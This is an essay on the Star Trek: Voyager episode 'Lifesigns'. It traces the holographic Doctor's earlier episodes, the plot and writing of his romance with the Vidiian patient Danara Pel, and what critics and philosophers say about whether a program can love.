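# Star Trek: Voyager's "Lifesigns" and whether a holographic Doctor can love

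## The Doctor before "Lifesigns"

"Lifesigns", a second-season episode of the American science fiction series *Star Trek: Voyager*, first aired on 26 February 1996. It is about the ship's physician, a computer program with a projected human body, who is known only as the Doctor and played by Robert Picardo. He falls in love with a patient, a dying alien physician named Danara Pel (some sources spell her first name Denara).

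The script relies on about a year of earlier episodes. Regular viewers knew why the ship's doctor was a program and why he never left two rooms. They also knew that the crew had only recently learned to be polite to him, and that Danara's people had done the crew a lot of harm.

### An emergency program with no relief

In the pilot, "Caretaker", aired on 16 January 1995, Captain Kathryn Janeway takes a newly commissioned ship, Voyager, in pursuit of a band of rebels called the Maquis. An alien energy beam throws both ships 70,000 light-years across the galaxy. The passage kills Voyager's first officer, its chief engineer and, according to Keith DeCandido's rewatch of the series for the website Reactor, its entire medical staff. Jammer's Reviews' *Star Trek: Voyager* guide puts the journey home at 75 years at maximum warp, the ship's top speed. The surviving rebels join Janeway's crew. So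 do two locals: Neelix, a salvager who becomes the cook, and Kes, a curious young woman who becomes the Doctor's assistant.

Two of the crew switch on the Emergency Medical Hologram, or EMH, because there are casualties and nobody left to treat them. He asks when his replacements will arrive, and they can't tell him. Any replacement is decades of travel away, so the hologram, meant as a temporary substitute, becomes the ship's only doctor.

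According to Memory Alpha, a fan-written Star Trek encyclopedia, an engineer named Lewis Zimmerman created the Doctor's program and gave it his own face. His team meant it to supplement living doctors in a crisis and to run for at most 1,500 hours, or about two months. They loaded it with the medical knowledge of every world in the Federation (the alliance of planets that the crew serves) and with more than five million surgical procedures. They gave it very little personality, but they did make it able to learn and to devise new treatments, and most of what happens to the character afterwards depends on these abilities.

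In Star Trek, devices called emitters produce holograms, computer-run figures that people can touch and that can act on their surroundings. The Doctor demonstrates this in an early episode by slapping the ship's pilot, Tom Paris. In the same episode he keeps Neelix alive with holographic lungs, which work only while Neelix lies perfectly still. The crew also uses this technology for recreation in a room called the holodeck, where they enter holographic places and play out stories with holographic people. Unlike most of those characters, who follow a script, the Doctor remembers, learns and complains.

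The Doctor can exist only where there are holographic emitters. Through 1995 and into 1996, only sickbay and the holodeck have them, and when he puts an arm through the sickbay door, the arm disappears. He does not get a mobile emitter until the third season, after "Lifesigns", so his romance in that episode has to take place in those two rooms.

### Treated as equipment

For the first few weeks, most of the crew treat the Doctor as they would a scanner. Anyone can switch him on or off. People talk as if he weren't there and often leave without switching him off. He is curt with patients, resents trivial complaints and likes to mention the prizes his work would have won him elsewhere.

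In "Eye of the Needle", which aired on 20 February 1995, a lieutenant who has hurt himself exercising speaks only to Kes and thanks only her, though the Doctor healed him. Kes asks the Doctor whether he noticed, and he replies that he has grown used to "being treated like a hypospray". A hypospray is the franchise's needleless syringe.

According to Memory Alpha's *Eye of the Needle* entry, Kes takes the matter to Captain Janeway, who has heard complaints about the Doctor's manner and is considering having him reprogrammed. Kes objects that he is alive, and Janeway answers that he is only a hologram. Kes points out that he is self-aware, communicates and can learn, but Janeway says he does so only because someone programmed him to. Kes then stops arguing that he is alive and asks whether being a hologram is any reason to deny him simple respect. Janeway hesitates and promises to look into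 it.

Only the last argument moves Janeway. She never concedes that the Doctor is alive or explains why an ability should count for less because an engineer put it there, but she accepts that she may owe him some consideration. When she visits sickbay, she finds that an ensign had shut him down while he was preparing a culture. He tells her that people leave him on for hours with nothing to do and turn him off without asking whether it is convenient. She offers him control over his deactivation, so that he can switch himself off and stop others from doing it.

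The same episode shows the limits of this change. The crew believes for a while that it can beam home through a wormhole. The Doctor hears of the plan last, from Kes, and he can't go because his program is part of sickbay's systems. He asks her to make sure he is switched off before everyone leaves. At the end he makes his first personal request, for a name. He tries one or two over the years but never settles on any.

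### The precedent of Data

DeCandido, in Reactor's *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* (2020), compares Kes's plea to "The Measure of a Man", an episode of the earlier series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* that aired on 13 February 1989. The comparison is a good one because *The Next Generation* also had an artificial officer, an android named Data, and *Voyager*'s writers inherited both the character type and the arguments that came with it.

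In "The Measure of a Man", a scientist named Bruce Maddox wants to dismantle Data to learn how to build more like him. Data doubts that the procedure is safe and refuses. When he is ordered to comply, he resigns. Maddox replies that Data can't resign because he is the property of Starfleet, the Federation's exploratory and military service. At the hearing that follows, Data's friend Commander Riker has to argue Maddox's side, and he makes his case by switching Data off in front of the court. Captain Picard, for the defence, uses Maddox's own three criteria for a sentient being: intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. He shows that Data meets the first two, then asks whether anyone present can measure the third. Nobody can. The judge admits that she can't either, and rules that Data has the right to choose.

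Data wins a share of personhood, meaning the standing of a being whose interests and choices count for its own sake, in morality or in law. The court protects him without deciding whether he is conscious, much as Janeway later does for the Doctor on a smaller scale. Riker uses Data's off switch as proof that he is a machine, and Janeway's first concession to the Doctor is to give him a say over his own.

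But unlike Data, the Doctor has no court ruling to protect him and depends on his captain's kindness. Nothing in "Eye of the Needle" makes Janeway's offer a right that she couldn't withdraw. Data's case doesn't obviously cover the Doctor either. When Data later builds a daughter, it turns out that the court settled only Data's own status, not that of androids in general, let alone holograms.

### Freya, and a crisis of identity

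The Doctor's first romantic attachment comes in "Heroes and Demons", which aired on 24 April 1995. Three crew members have vanished inside a holodeck version of *Beowulf*, the Old English poem about a monster-slayer. Janeway sends the Doctor in after them because whatever dematerialised them can't dematerialise a hologram. It is his first time outside sickbay. He smells plants, eats food cautiously, and takes the name Schweitzer. He meets Freya, a shield-maiden whom the scriptwriter, Naren Shankar, added to the story as a love interest for him. She kisses him and invites him to her bed. Later she steps into a fight on his behalf and dies saying "Farewell, Schweitzer". When Janeway wants to put a name on his commendation, he declines to use Schweitzer because, according to Reactor, the memory is too painful.

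After Freya's death, the Doctor gives up the name he had wanted and found. The loss is an odd one, and a sceptic could describe the whole affair as one program responding to another. Freya is a simple hologram who challenges the Doctor exactly as she challenged the two officers before him, because the program runs the same scene for every newcomer. She dies protecting him even though a sword can't hurt him, as he had shown earlier by letting a blade pass through him. Presumably, anyone could also restart the story and find her alive.

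In "Projections", which aired on 11 September 1995, the Doctor becomes unsure what he is. He wakes aboard a seemingly deserted ship and finds that he bleeds, feels pain and registers life signs, while the people around him register none. When Janeway orders the computer to shut off all holograms, she and the others vanish and he remains. A visitor then tells him that he is the human Lewis Zimmerman, that Voyager is a simulation he has been running, and that he must destroy the ship to get out before radiation kills him. A second visitor tells him that he is a program and that destroying the simulated ship will destroy him too. Both stories fit what he can see. The actual cause is a radiation surge that hit the computer while he was on the holodeck, which led his own program to produce the delusion. DeCandido (2020), in *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch*, describes the closing scene, in which Kes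 tells the Doctor that every living thing sometimes questions why it exists. The Doctor then tests the sickbay door, watches his arm disappear, and is rather relieved.

A later episode, "Tattoo", offers a more modest but more useful piece of evidence. Tired of whining patients, the Doctor gives himself a simulated 29-hour flu to show that illness is no excuse for bad temper. When it hasn't lifted by the thirtieth hour, he feels frightened and helpless. Kes admits that she secretly extended it because she thinks an illness with a known end is hardly an illness. Memory Alpha lists pain among the things his original program did not include. He had added the symptoms himself, but he had not programmed the fear.

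### Performing a feeling and having one

In "In Theory", a Next Generation episode from June 1991, a colleague named Jenna D'Sora takes a liking to Data. According to theLogBook's *In Theory* entry, he first protests that he has no human feelings, then tries to emulate them. Jammer's Reviews recounts that he asks his friends for advice (the ship's counsellor urges care, Riker encourages him, and Picard has no advice about women), decides that he may learn something about people, and writes a special program for the relationship. Ronald D. Moore, one of the episode's two writers, had been thinking about Spock, the reserved alien officer of the original 1960s series. Inverse quotes him on the women who wrote to Leonard Nimoy, who played Spock, each convinced that she could reach the character's heart where nobody else had.

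A functional emotion steers attention, choice and behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anything is felt. A felt emotion is consciously experienced. Data's courtship program may give him some functional emotion, since it governs how he treats Jenna for as long as it runs. He says he has no felt emotions, which makes the episode simple to interpret.

The distinction matters for feelings but not for Neelix's holographic lungs. They put oxygen into his blood, which is all anyone could ask of lungs, and nobody aboard wonders whether they truly breathe. The question is harder to settle for grief or love. Someone could accept that the Doctor's distress over Freya did everything distress does and still ask whether he felt it.

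By the start of 1996, the Doctor clearly has the functional kind. He avoids a name because of what it recalls, and he panics over a fever that won't end. Unlike Data, he did not write these reactions for a purpose, and they surprise him. He also talks as though he feels them, but the 1995 episodes never test whether he does, and a program with a human bedside vocabulary might talk that way whether or not it felt anything.

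Much of the impression that the Doctor has an inner life comes from Picardo's performance, though Picardo expected little from the part. In an interview quoted in the m0vie blog's review of "Lifesigns", he recalls telling friends that he had landed a good job, one that would probably run seven years and put his daughters through college, but that he had "the worst character on the show". He had accepted a part described as a "colourless, humourless" computer program. He didn't know Star Trek well, so he hadn't realised that its artificial characters had taken over Spock's role as the non-human outsider who, in Picardo's account, aspires to be human. Audiences had warmed to Data in that role, and he thinks they warmed to the Doctor for the same reason, after which the writers gave the Doctor more to do.

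The m0vie blog criticizes Voyager for being in danger of recycling Data's story, but it also notes that the Doctor is openly emotional in a way that Data never was. Unlike Data, who studies feelings he doesn't have, the Doctor has shown irritation, vanity and hurt since his first weeks on duty, but he lacks practice with them.

### The Vidiians and the Phage

Danara is a Vidiian, and the crew's two meetings with her people before "Lifesigns" had gone badly. In "Phage", which aired on 6 February 1995, a Vidiian ambushes Neelix in a cave and removes his lungs with a transporter beam. The Vidiians suffer from the Phage, an incurable disease that has been destroying their tissue for many generations. They survive by replacing damaged tissue with parts from other species. They prefer to take organs from the dead, but take them from the living when desperate.

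Janeway catches the two men responsible, but Neelix's lungs are already inside one of them, and removing the lungs would kill him. She has no court to hand the men over to and doesn't want to keep them in a cell for decades, so she lets them go and warns that she will meet any further attack with deadly force. In gratitude, one of them helps transplant a lung from Kes into Neelix, an operation beyond Federation medicine. The same man scans the Doctor and remarks that, according to his readings, the Doctor isn't there.

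"Faces", from 8 May 1995, is much darker. Vidiians capture Paris, a crewman named Durst, and the chief engineer, B'Elanna Torres, who is half human and half Klingon, a hardy warrior species. The Vidiians are too weak for heavy work, so they make prisoners work until they collapse and then harvest their organs. A scientist named Sulan suspects that Klingons can resist the Phage. He extracts Torres's Klingon DNA and uses it to create a fully Klingon woman to experiment on, which leaves the original Torres fully human. He also kills Durst and grafts the dead man's face onto his own, hoping the Klingon Torres will find him less repulsive. The Klingon Torres dies shielding her human self during the escape, and the Doctor has to restore the Klingon DNA to keep the human Torres alive. Janeway does not use the deadly force she had promised, and the crew retrieves its own people but leaves the other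 prisoners behind.

The m0vie blog points out that both episodes are built like horror films. Danara will be the first Vidiian with both a first name and a surname. She will need a graft of brain tissue that resists the Phage, and Torres is the only person aboard who can provide it.

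## The story of "Lifesigns" and how it was written

Voyager answers a distress call from a Vidiian shuttle with one person aboard, a woman close to death. The crew beams her to sickbay, where the Doctor and Kes find that the Phage has ruined much of her body, and that surgeons have already replaced many parts of it, inside and out. The nearest Vidiian outpost is 22 days away. Janeway agrees to take her there if she lives that long.

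### A mind in the holobuffer

The Doctor can talk to his patient only because she already has a cortical implant. DeCandido explains in his Reactor rewatch that the implant stores her synaptic patterns, the episode's term for the information in her brain that makes up her mind. It is failing because the nerves it connects to no longer work properly. According to TrekCore's *Lifesigns Synopsis*, which reprints the official summary, the Doctor puts her body into stasis and moves the patterns into sickbay's holobuffer, a store in the computer. He then takes undamaged chromosomes from her cerebellum, reconstructs her original DNA, and has the computer project her as she would have been without the Phage. She wakes up once he has loaded her patterns into this hologram.

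The arrangement can last only a few days, because the patterns start to degrade in the holobuffer. Within that time, the Doctor must repair her brain enough to put her mind back. He can slow the decay by switching her hologram off for a while. To repair her brain, he wants to graft some of Torres's Phage-resistant brain tissue into the patient's parietal lobe. He warns that the graft won't cure her, and he will need several days to learn whether it has taken.

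He puts this to Torres badly, assuring her that he only needs to drill a two-millimetre hole in her skull. Torres still has nightmares about her captivity and refuses. Then Danara comes in and apologises. She says her people have fought the disease for so long that many of their politicians and scientists never developed any compassion for the people whose organs keep them alive. She promises not to ask for anything against Torres's will, and Torres agrees to donate.

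Viewers have criticized the time limit ever since. A programmer commenting on Jammer's Reviews objects that hardware wears out but data doesn't, and calls the decay a ticking clock that also keeps characters from living forever in a computer. Another commenter asks why the Vidiians don't all move their minds into machines, or into new bodies free of the Phage. These complaints are fair, because the Doctor is a program on the same ship and has run for a year without fading, so the rule looks made for this plot. But the plot needs the rule. If Danara could stay a hologram indefinitely, she would have no reason to return to her body, and the Doctor would have no reason to persuade her to.

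### The evening at Sandrine's

Danara cries when she first sees herself in a mirror. The Doctor, who has been explaining how clever his solution is, asks almost accusingly why she is crying. She says she never thought she would see herself this way again. Jim Wright, in his 1996 review *Lifesigns*, remarks that the Doctor doesn't recognise happy tears. Danara has had the Phage since she was seven. She is a hematologist and fell ill on her way home from treating other patients, so the Doctor invites her to help with her own case.

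The Doctor works beside her and shows off, telling her that he carries the medical knowledge of more than 3,000 cultures. When he suggests switching her off to rest, she refuses, because she is free of pain for the first time in years and wants to enjoy it. She would like to see the ship. Neither of them can leave sickbay on foot, so he transfers them to the holodeck, to a simulated Marseille bar called Sandrine's that Tom Paris uses for recreation.

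There Danara talks about home, where the authorities restrict gatherings as a danger to public health. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek Voyager* (2014) quotes her line that her people spend so much effort saving lives that "they don't know how to live anymore". When a holographic gigolo asks her to dance, she shrinks back. The Doctor tells her about his creator and his own achievements, and says the hardest was curing Neelix of the hiccups. She laughs and tells him he is funny, and he replies, deadpan, that she should consider it part of her treatment. She watches the dancers and asks why he can't dance, and he says it isn't in his programming.

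When Danara learns that the Doctor has no name, she asks whether she may call him Shmullus, after an uncle who also made her laugh. He tries it out and thinks he likes the sound. One commenter on Jammer's Reviews finds it creepy to name a love interest after an uncle, though the uncle seems to represent what little fun Danara has had. The Doctor had picked the name Schweitzer for himself, but Danara gives him Shmullus, and only she ever uses it. The crew go on calling him Doctor. Nine months later *Cinefantastique* (1996), a magazine about fantastic film and television, was still calling him "Doc Zimmerman", and Picardo told its reporter that he didn't know whether the writers would ever settle the question of his name.

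### A malfunction, a refusal and a date

Soon the Doctor can't keep his mind on his work. Kes finds him running a diagnostic on himself, convinced that something is wrong with his program. When he describes the symptoms, she tells him that he is attracted to Danara. He says that is impossible, since nobody programmed him for it. She reminds him that his program adapts. He concedes this but protests that he doesn't want to adapt to this situation. Her answer, "Romance is not a malfunction", is the line most people remember from the episode.

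The scene is a good one for anyone curious about the Doctor's mind, because he notices the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. His concentration lapses and his thoughts keep returning to one person, and he treats these as faults because they make him a less efficient doctor. Wright says he feels the same way when he falls in love. Kes offers the Doctor a different name for what he has observed, without changing his program, and he acts on it. Whether that name is correct is a harder question than the script makes it seem.

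He acts on it tactlessly. During a procedure on Danara's brain, with Kes standing there, he tells Danara that he is "romantically attracted" to her and asks whether she feels the same. Kes is horrified. Danara says they should keep their association professional, and he continues the operation, visibly distracted. Afterwards he asks Paris for advice, assuming that Paris has had "a great deal of experience being rejected by women".

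Danara, meanwhile, admits to Kes that she likes the Doctor. His manner had left her unsure whether he was serious, and even in her new body she can't believe that anybody would want her. *In 'Lifesigns,' It's What's on the Inside That Counts* (2020), an essay on the official Star Trek website, attributes her refusal to a fear that he was interested only in her holographic face.

Paris lends the Doctor a holodeck program of a 1957 Chevrolet parked on a hill above a colony on Mars. The Doctor brings flowers, chocolates and a stuffed bear, but clearly Danara has no use for them and he has no idea why he is giving them to her. He has also given himself a dancing subroutine in case he needs it. Then they look at the stars, which are new to her, and both relax. The car radio plays "I Only Have Eyes for You", and they kiss. According to Memory Alpha's production notes, the writers, at least by the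 fourth season, took the pair to have had sex in the car after the scene ends. In the next scene the Doctor is cheerful enough to record his first log as chief medical officer.

### The poisoning and the last dance

Danara's brain then begins to reject the graft. The Doctor can't understand why at first, but he finds that somebody has given her the wrong drug and suspects a crew member with a grudge against Vidiians. Before he can investigate, Danara confesses that she injected her own body with a poison called nytoxinol. He points out that her hologram will die too, because the computer can't hold her patterns for long. She says of the body on the table, "I don't ever want to be her again," and tells him she knows she will die but would rather have a few days as a hologram than years in that body.

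She describes asking her mother, when she was nine, why her best friend, Mala, no longer came to play. Her mother said the other children were afraid of her. "Before I met you, I was just a disease," she tells the Doctor. He answers that he loves her, doesn't care what she looks like, and doesn't want to lose her. He says they will have longer together if she goes back, and reminds her of the patients who need her.

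The Doctor's plea addresses her fear of rejection better than her other reasons for not going back to her old body. Her holographic body is pretty, but it is also free of pain, and nothing he says will make the old one hurt less. Wright, who rather admired the scene, says he can't blame her for dreading the return. The Doctor can offer her his company for the rest of the trip and a reason to think that someone could love her even when she is sick. She accepts. He clears the poison, the graft takes, and he returns her mind to her body.

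In the last scene, the Doctor waits alone at Sandrine's. Danara comes in, nervous and in her own scarred body. He strokes her cheek and starts some music, and they dance.

### Biller's teenager and Taylor's ending

Kenneth Biller, the series' executive story editor, wrote the script, which had the working titles "Untitled Doctor" and "Magnetism". He told *Cinefantastique* that he wanted to take a scientist who was "totally efficient and confident" but knew nothing about romance, and see him "essentially become a teenager". The parked car represented the awkwardness that Biller thought everyone goes through when they discover love. He was less pleased with the two continuing subplots, in which Paris lands in the brig for insubordination and a crewman named Jonas spies for the ship's enemies. In a passage that Darren Mooney quotes on the m0vie blog, Biller complained that cutting to them made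 it seem that the engineers had put on another episode.

Biller's description would fit a shy human surgeon just as well. The same is mostly true of the finished script, where the comedy comes from the Doctor's inexperience, though the jokes use machine terms (malfunction, subroutine, adaptation).

The ending gave the staff more trouble. Memory Alpha quotes Jeri Taylor, who co-created and helped run the series, as saying that they changed it "I don't know how many times". In one version, Danara stays a hologram and dies within days because she values a short time "whole and beautiful" more than a return to her diseased body. The writers dropped it because they felt it was "an irresponsible message to send". Memory Alpha contrasts Danara's final choice with that of Vina, a disfigured woman in the first Star Trek pilot, "The Cage", who stays on an alien world to keep an illusion of beauty.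 The captain in that story doesn't seem to question her decision.

Taylor was understandably worried about what viewers with an illness might take from the story. The discarded version would have implied that Danara was right to think a body like hers isn't worth living in. The Doctor could also have sworn that her looks made no difference to him, and she would have died before he had to show it. In the broadcast ending, he shows it with one gesture and hardly any dialogue.

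### What the story is about

Taylor thought the message was that people who are ill "deserve to be loved" without being judged by their illness. Picardo, according to the same notes, focused on what the Doctor learns from loving Danara. In his view, the Doctor falls for "the real her, the horrifyingly deformed her", and the story is about learning to love the inner person without being distracted by the exterior.

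The plot complicates Picardo's version. The Doctor falls in love over several days with a woman who looks radiant throughout, and he never has a conversation with the scarred Danara until the last scene. He does treat her ravaged body from the first minute without recoiling, but he doesn't seem to care about anybody's looks. Tim Lynch, in his 1996 review *Lifesigns*, says the Doctor is about the only character who could keep a promise that her appearance won't matter. That makes the promise believable, but it also makes the Doctor an odd model for the rest of us, since he has no prejudice to overcome. TrekToday's *Retro Review* similarly says he understands her condition too well to feel the horror or pity she expects.

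Mooney reads the Phage as a metaphor for AIDS and suspects that the name "Vidiian" plays on "VD", for venereal disease. He thinks the earlier Vidiian episodes drew their horror from fear of the disease, as 1980s films about bodies turning against their owners had done, while "Lifesigns" focuses on the people who have it. He points to the friend who stopped visiting, the way Danara shrinks from the gigolo's hand, and her gratitude that the Doctor has made her a woman he is "not afraid to touch". TrekToday's reviewer also calls AIDS "the obvious analogy" for an audience in 1996, and recalls that before better drugs arrived, sores, swelling and weight loss left many patients barely recognisable to the people who loved them. A gay viewer who commented on Jammer's Reviews had always taken the Phage for HIV and found the episode especially touching for that reason.

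The details fit well, especially the childhood scene. Still, Taylor spoke about illness in general and named no disease, so the fit is better evidence of how the episode affects viewers than of what its makers planned. The allegory also has an ugly side, because the Vidiians kidnap people and cut them up. Mooney concedes that the first-season version was hardly progressive, and adds that a franchise with so few openly gay characters could give only a narrow picture of the epidemic. Danara improves the allegory, because she is ashamed of what her people do and the episode never raises the question of how she caught the disease or whether she deserved it.

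### The critics on the romance

Reviewers in 1996 disagreed about the courtship. Lynch gave the episode about 5.5 out of 10 and found the romance dull and stereotyped, like earlier Star Trek stories about innocents in love, such as Data's in "In Theory". Paris annoyed him most, because he tells the Doctor what women like as though every woman on every planet liked the same things. Lynch called these lessons "pickup techniques". He thought Danara's wish to be more than a disease worked and praised Susan Diol, who plays her, but found Torres's change of heart too quick.

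Jammer's Reviews gave the episode 3.5 stars out of four and liked the scenes that bored Lynch. Its reviewer admired the chemistry between Picardo and Diol, and was relieved that the couple's troubles came from their own decisions rather than the contrived technical crises of other Star Trek romances. Wright gave it 7.25 out of 10. *Cinefantastique* gave it four stars and thought the parked car scene, in which two holograms act out a very human moment on a fake Mars, was worthy of Philip K. Dick, the American novelist known for stories in which people can't tell the real from the artificial. Picardo told the magazine that "Lifesigns" was probably his character's best episode so far.

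DeCandido, who gave the episode 9 out of 10 in his later rewatch, partly agrees with Lynch: he is tired of Star Trek treating relationships like a 1950s sitcom. But he thinks Paris's advice is meant as a joke in this script, since the presents fall flat and the evening improves only when the couple forget about them. That seems right about the flowers and the bear, but less convincing about the car and the love song, which also come from Paris and work perfectly. A commenter on MetaFilter's FanFare forum wished that two holograms with a holodeck had done something stranger than sit in a parked car.

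DeCandido is also maddened that nobody mentions Freya. Picardo himself called Danara the Doctor's first romance in the *Cinefantastique* interview. DeCandido takes a point off for the parting. Danara has patients to go back to, Voyager is heading for Earth, and the Doctor can't leave the ship, so they have to separate. The episode ends at the dance, and the next one turns to other events. Apart from a brief reunion during a firefight later that season, viewers never see how he takes the loss.

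## What the episode assumes about a machine's feelings

Danara wonders for a while whether the Doctor is serious about her, but nobody in "Lifesigns" asks whether a program can be serious about someone. Doux Reviews says that the Doctor seems to be developing sentience "or something" and that the writers don't really go into the philosophy.

They rely on some all the same. The story makes four assumptions:

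- Love is an adaptation of the Doctor's program and not a fault in it.
- It makes no difference whether a mind runs on a brain or a computer.
- The Doctor's own report, with Kes's support, is enough to show what he feels.
- Love is for the person and not for the body.

### An adaptation or a fault

Kes's talk of adaptation explains the Doctor's behaviour quite well. Zimmerman's team gave him the ability to learn, he has run far longer than they planned, and he is spending his days with someone who shares his work and laughs at his jokes. A program that changes with experience could easily start giving one person more attention than its other tasks, and then act to keep her company. That would be a functional emotion. But adaptation alone doesn't show that he feels anything, since spam filters also adapt and few people think they have feelings.

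Kes also makes adaptation and malfunction sound more opposed than they are. Something is a fault only relative to a purpose. Engineers who wanted a surgeon would call a program faulty if it lost concentration during brain surgery. The Doctor may disagree once he cares about more than surgery. Kes generously invites him to judge himself by his own purposes, but this assumes he has some.

One commenter on Jammer's Reviews can't accept the premise, arguing that the Doctor's designers meant him to fill in briefly during emergencies. If he can go on dates, they must have created a sentient being by accident, which the commenter calls lazy writing. The commenter finds Data easier to believe in because a genius built him as a learning machine. Others in the thread reply that the Doctor learns too, and that Zimmerman, who was brilliant, arrogant and fond of women, based the Doctor's personality on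 his own. Another recalls that Jeri Taylor's notes for the series described a "Moriarty-style hologram". Moriarty, a holodeck villain in *The Next Generation*, became self-aware by accident, so the franchise had already used the idea.

These replies explain how an emergency surgeon could fall in love, but not why anyone would build one that could. A programmer in the same thread argues that an EMH needs to learn new medicine, but that its developers would hardly want romance to distract it. Presumably they didn't, but they did want a program that could devise new treatments and deal with frightened strangers, and learning that flexible may be hard to confine to medicine.

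### Two minds in one computer

No character makes the episode's best argument that the Doctor can feel. For several days, Danara's mind runs on Voyager's computer, as his does, and the ship projects both their bodies. Nobody aboard thinks her feelings stopped when the Doctor moved her mind out of her brain. If they didn't stop, a mind can feel while running on that computer, so being a program doesn't by itself rule out the Doctor's feelings.

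A sceptic could answer that Danara's feelings did stop, and that the crew spent those days with a convincing imitation of her. That reading is consistent, but it makes the story horrifying, because the imitation poisons the real woman's body and the Doctor then pleads with unfeeling software to let him save his patient. It would also be hard to say when her feelings ended. According to Reactor, her implant was already processing her nerve impulses, so a device was doing part of her brain's work before Voyager found her.

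However, this argument removes only one reason to doubt the Doctor and gives no reason to believe him. Danara's patterns came from a living brain that had felt things since childhood, so her feelings would survive the transfer if it preserved whatever made them possible. Engineers wrote the Doctor's program to treat patients, and nobody knows whether they included anything equivalent or whether he has since acquired it. Freya ran on the same computer, and few viewers would say that she loved him.

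The Doctor's resemblance to Zimmerman narrows the gap only slightly. In *Love in the Time of AI*, the philosopher Amy Kind discusses "Be Right Back", a *Black Mirror* episode in which a grieving woman orders a robot replica of her dead partner, Ash, based on his social media posts. The replica talks much as Ash did, but it doesn't react when glass pierces its palm. When she dislikes a response, it tries another, which to Kind looks more like an algorithm than a choice. The Doctor got a face and a temperament from Zimmerman, which seems closer to the replica's outward copy of Ash than to Danara's hologram, which runs on information from her brain. He does better than the replica in one respect, because he can't drop his attraction to Danara when it becomes inconvenient.

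Another commenter on Jammer's Reviews objects that the Doctor has no hormones and so no reason to be attracted to anyone. But Danara's holographic body presumably has no working glands either, and she falls for him. In *The Technological Future of Love*, the philosophers Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021) describe research that explains love through the brain chemistry of lust, attraction and attachment. They accept this biological side but think love also has a psychological and social side that chemistry alone doesn't capture. On their view, the Doctor would lack the biological side of human love but might still have the rest.

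The same commenter would have preferred a story in which the Doctor feels friendship and mistakes it for romance. This idea is harder to dismiss, because the Doctor has very little experience and takes Kes's word for it when she tells him he is attracted to Danara.

### Taking his word for it

The episode examines the Doctor's feelings only in his chat with Kes. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, by contrast, Data had to go through a hearing just to keep the right to refuse an operation.

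Kes doesn't ask the Doctor to prove that he is in love, and people mostly treat their friends the same way. But when a human friend says she is in love, we have more to go on than her words. She is built like us, and we know from our own experience what usually lies behind a statement like that. Kes has no such likeness to the Doctor to rely on, and his human bedside vocabulary is weak evidence of feeling.

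The Doctor's actions are stronger evidence. Kind discusses David Levy, a writer on human-robot relationships, who argues that if a robot says "I love you" and otherwise behaves as if it does, we should accept the statement. She agrees that it would be biased to reject behaviour exactly like a human lover's only because a machine produced it. But she objects that a good actor can also behave lovingly without being in love, so love must involve a certain state of mind as well as behaviour.

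The Doctor's symptoms start before he has any idea what they are, and he reports them as defects. An actor would know what he was pretending to feel, so deliberate pretence is very unlikely. The symptoms could still come from a process that produces every outward sign of love without any felt emotion.

A commenter on Jammer's Reviews raised a subtler doubt. The Doctor may imitate emotion without feeling it, but sincerely believe that he feels it because he has no living body to compare with. The commenter then asks how his experience would differ from ours. The answer depends on what "believes" means. If it consciously seems to the Doctor that he is in love, then he already feels something, even if he is wrong to call it love. If his belief is only a stored entry that makes him say "I love you", it is not evidence of feeling. It isn't an illusion either, because an illusion has to appear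 to somebody.

A test could only partly show whether the Doctor has emotions. Torres could presumably confirm a functional emotion by searching his program for whatever keeps pulling his attention back to Danara. But the crew has no better way to detect felt emotion than the court had to measure Data's consciousness when Picard asked it to. That excuses them for not testing the Doctor, though it is still odd that nobody is curious whether he feels anything.

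### The person and the body

When the Doctor assures Danara that he doesn't care what she looks like, he treats her body as something she could do without, as he did when he moved her mind from her brain to a hologram. The idea that love should look beyond the body is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) describes Socrates' view in Plato's *Symposium* that desire for a beautiful body is a deficient response, which ought to grow into love for the beauty of a person's soul. The Doctor appears to start with the soul, although if the writers are right about what happened in the Chevrolet, he isn't indifferent to bodies.

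Danara has reason to disagree with the Doctor. She is in pain, and as Doux Reviews notes, she can't escape the feeling that her body has turned on her and that she no longer looks like herself. Telling her that her body doesn't matter is a kind way to express his love, but it doesn't fit her experience.

The assumption also becomes strange if a mind is information. Most people think a loved one can't be replaced without loss. But a computer that can hold Danara's patterns could presumably hold two copies, and then two women would remember the evening on Mars. The Doctor would have to decide whether he loved one of them or both, and he couldn't settle it by saying he loves "the person, not the body." The script avoids this problem because it moves her patterns around but never copies them.

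### Just a guy, courting his patient

A commenter in the FanFare discussion complains that when the writers look at the Doctor, "they're just seeing a guy". The commenter is glad the Doctor isn't a copy of Data but points out that he still isn't human, and wants science fiction to explore what other kinds of intelligence might be like.

A human designed the Doctor in his own image, and the Doctor learned what he knows of social life from a mostly human crew, so his idea of romance would probably look human too. That explains the flowers, but not why the script ignores how love might be different for him. For instance, he can add a dancing subroutine before a date, but nobody asks whether he could also delete his attraction to Danara, or whether he ought to.

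A more practical objection in the same discussion is that Danara is the Doctor's patient. Medical codes generally forbid doctors to court their patients, because patients depend on their doctors and doctors need clear judgment. The original poster finds the romance "somewhat excusable" because Danara is a fellow physician who helps with her own treatment. The commenter who complained about "just a guy" accepts that the writers might get away with it this time, but is uncomfortable that the episode never mentions the problem and thinks they could have found another way for the Doctor to meet a woman.

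Danara's training lets her understand what the Doctor is doing to her, but she still depends on him. He is the only doctor within reach, and he controls the hologram she is living in. A few months earlier the crew were switching him off without asking, and now he can do the same to her. He first declares his feelings in the middle of a procedure on her brain. In his favour, he goes on treating her after she turns him down, so she loses nothing by refusing. He also asks before switching her off for a rest, and accepts her answer when she says no. Still, a human colleague would have told him to hand the case to another doctor, which isn't possible on Voyager.

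A commenter on Jammer's Reviews thinks the Doctor wronged his patient even before the courtship. He gave her a holographic body she had never thought possible, knowing he would have to take it away, and the commenter calls this very cruel. But she was unconscious and close to death, so he couldn't ask her first, and the hologram was his only way to talk to her.

These ethical complaints differ from the doubts about hormones and imitation because they assume that the Doctor, unlike a scanner, can be guilty of professional misconduct.

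### Judging the plea

Philosophers disagree about what love is, and their accounts differ on whether the Doctor can love. His plea to Danara after the poisoning is a good test of these accounts. He tells her that before they met he was "just a projection of photons held together by force fields", doing a job. Now, he says, "I'm living, learning what it means to be with someone, to love someone." He doesn't think he can go back to the way things were, and he begs her not to die.

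On one account of love, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls robust concern, loving someone means caring about her good for her own sake. The Doctor wants Danara to live for years instead of days, and he reminds her of the patients she cares about. He will also have more time with her if she agrees, but mixed motives needn't count against him. The philosopher Monique Wonderly adds that romantic love involves finding the other person important to oneself. The Doctor's fear of going back to his old life closely fits her description.

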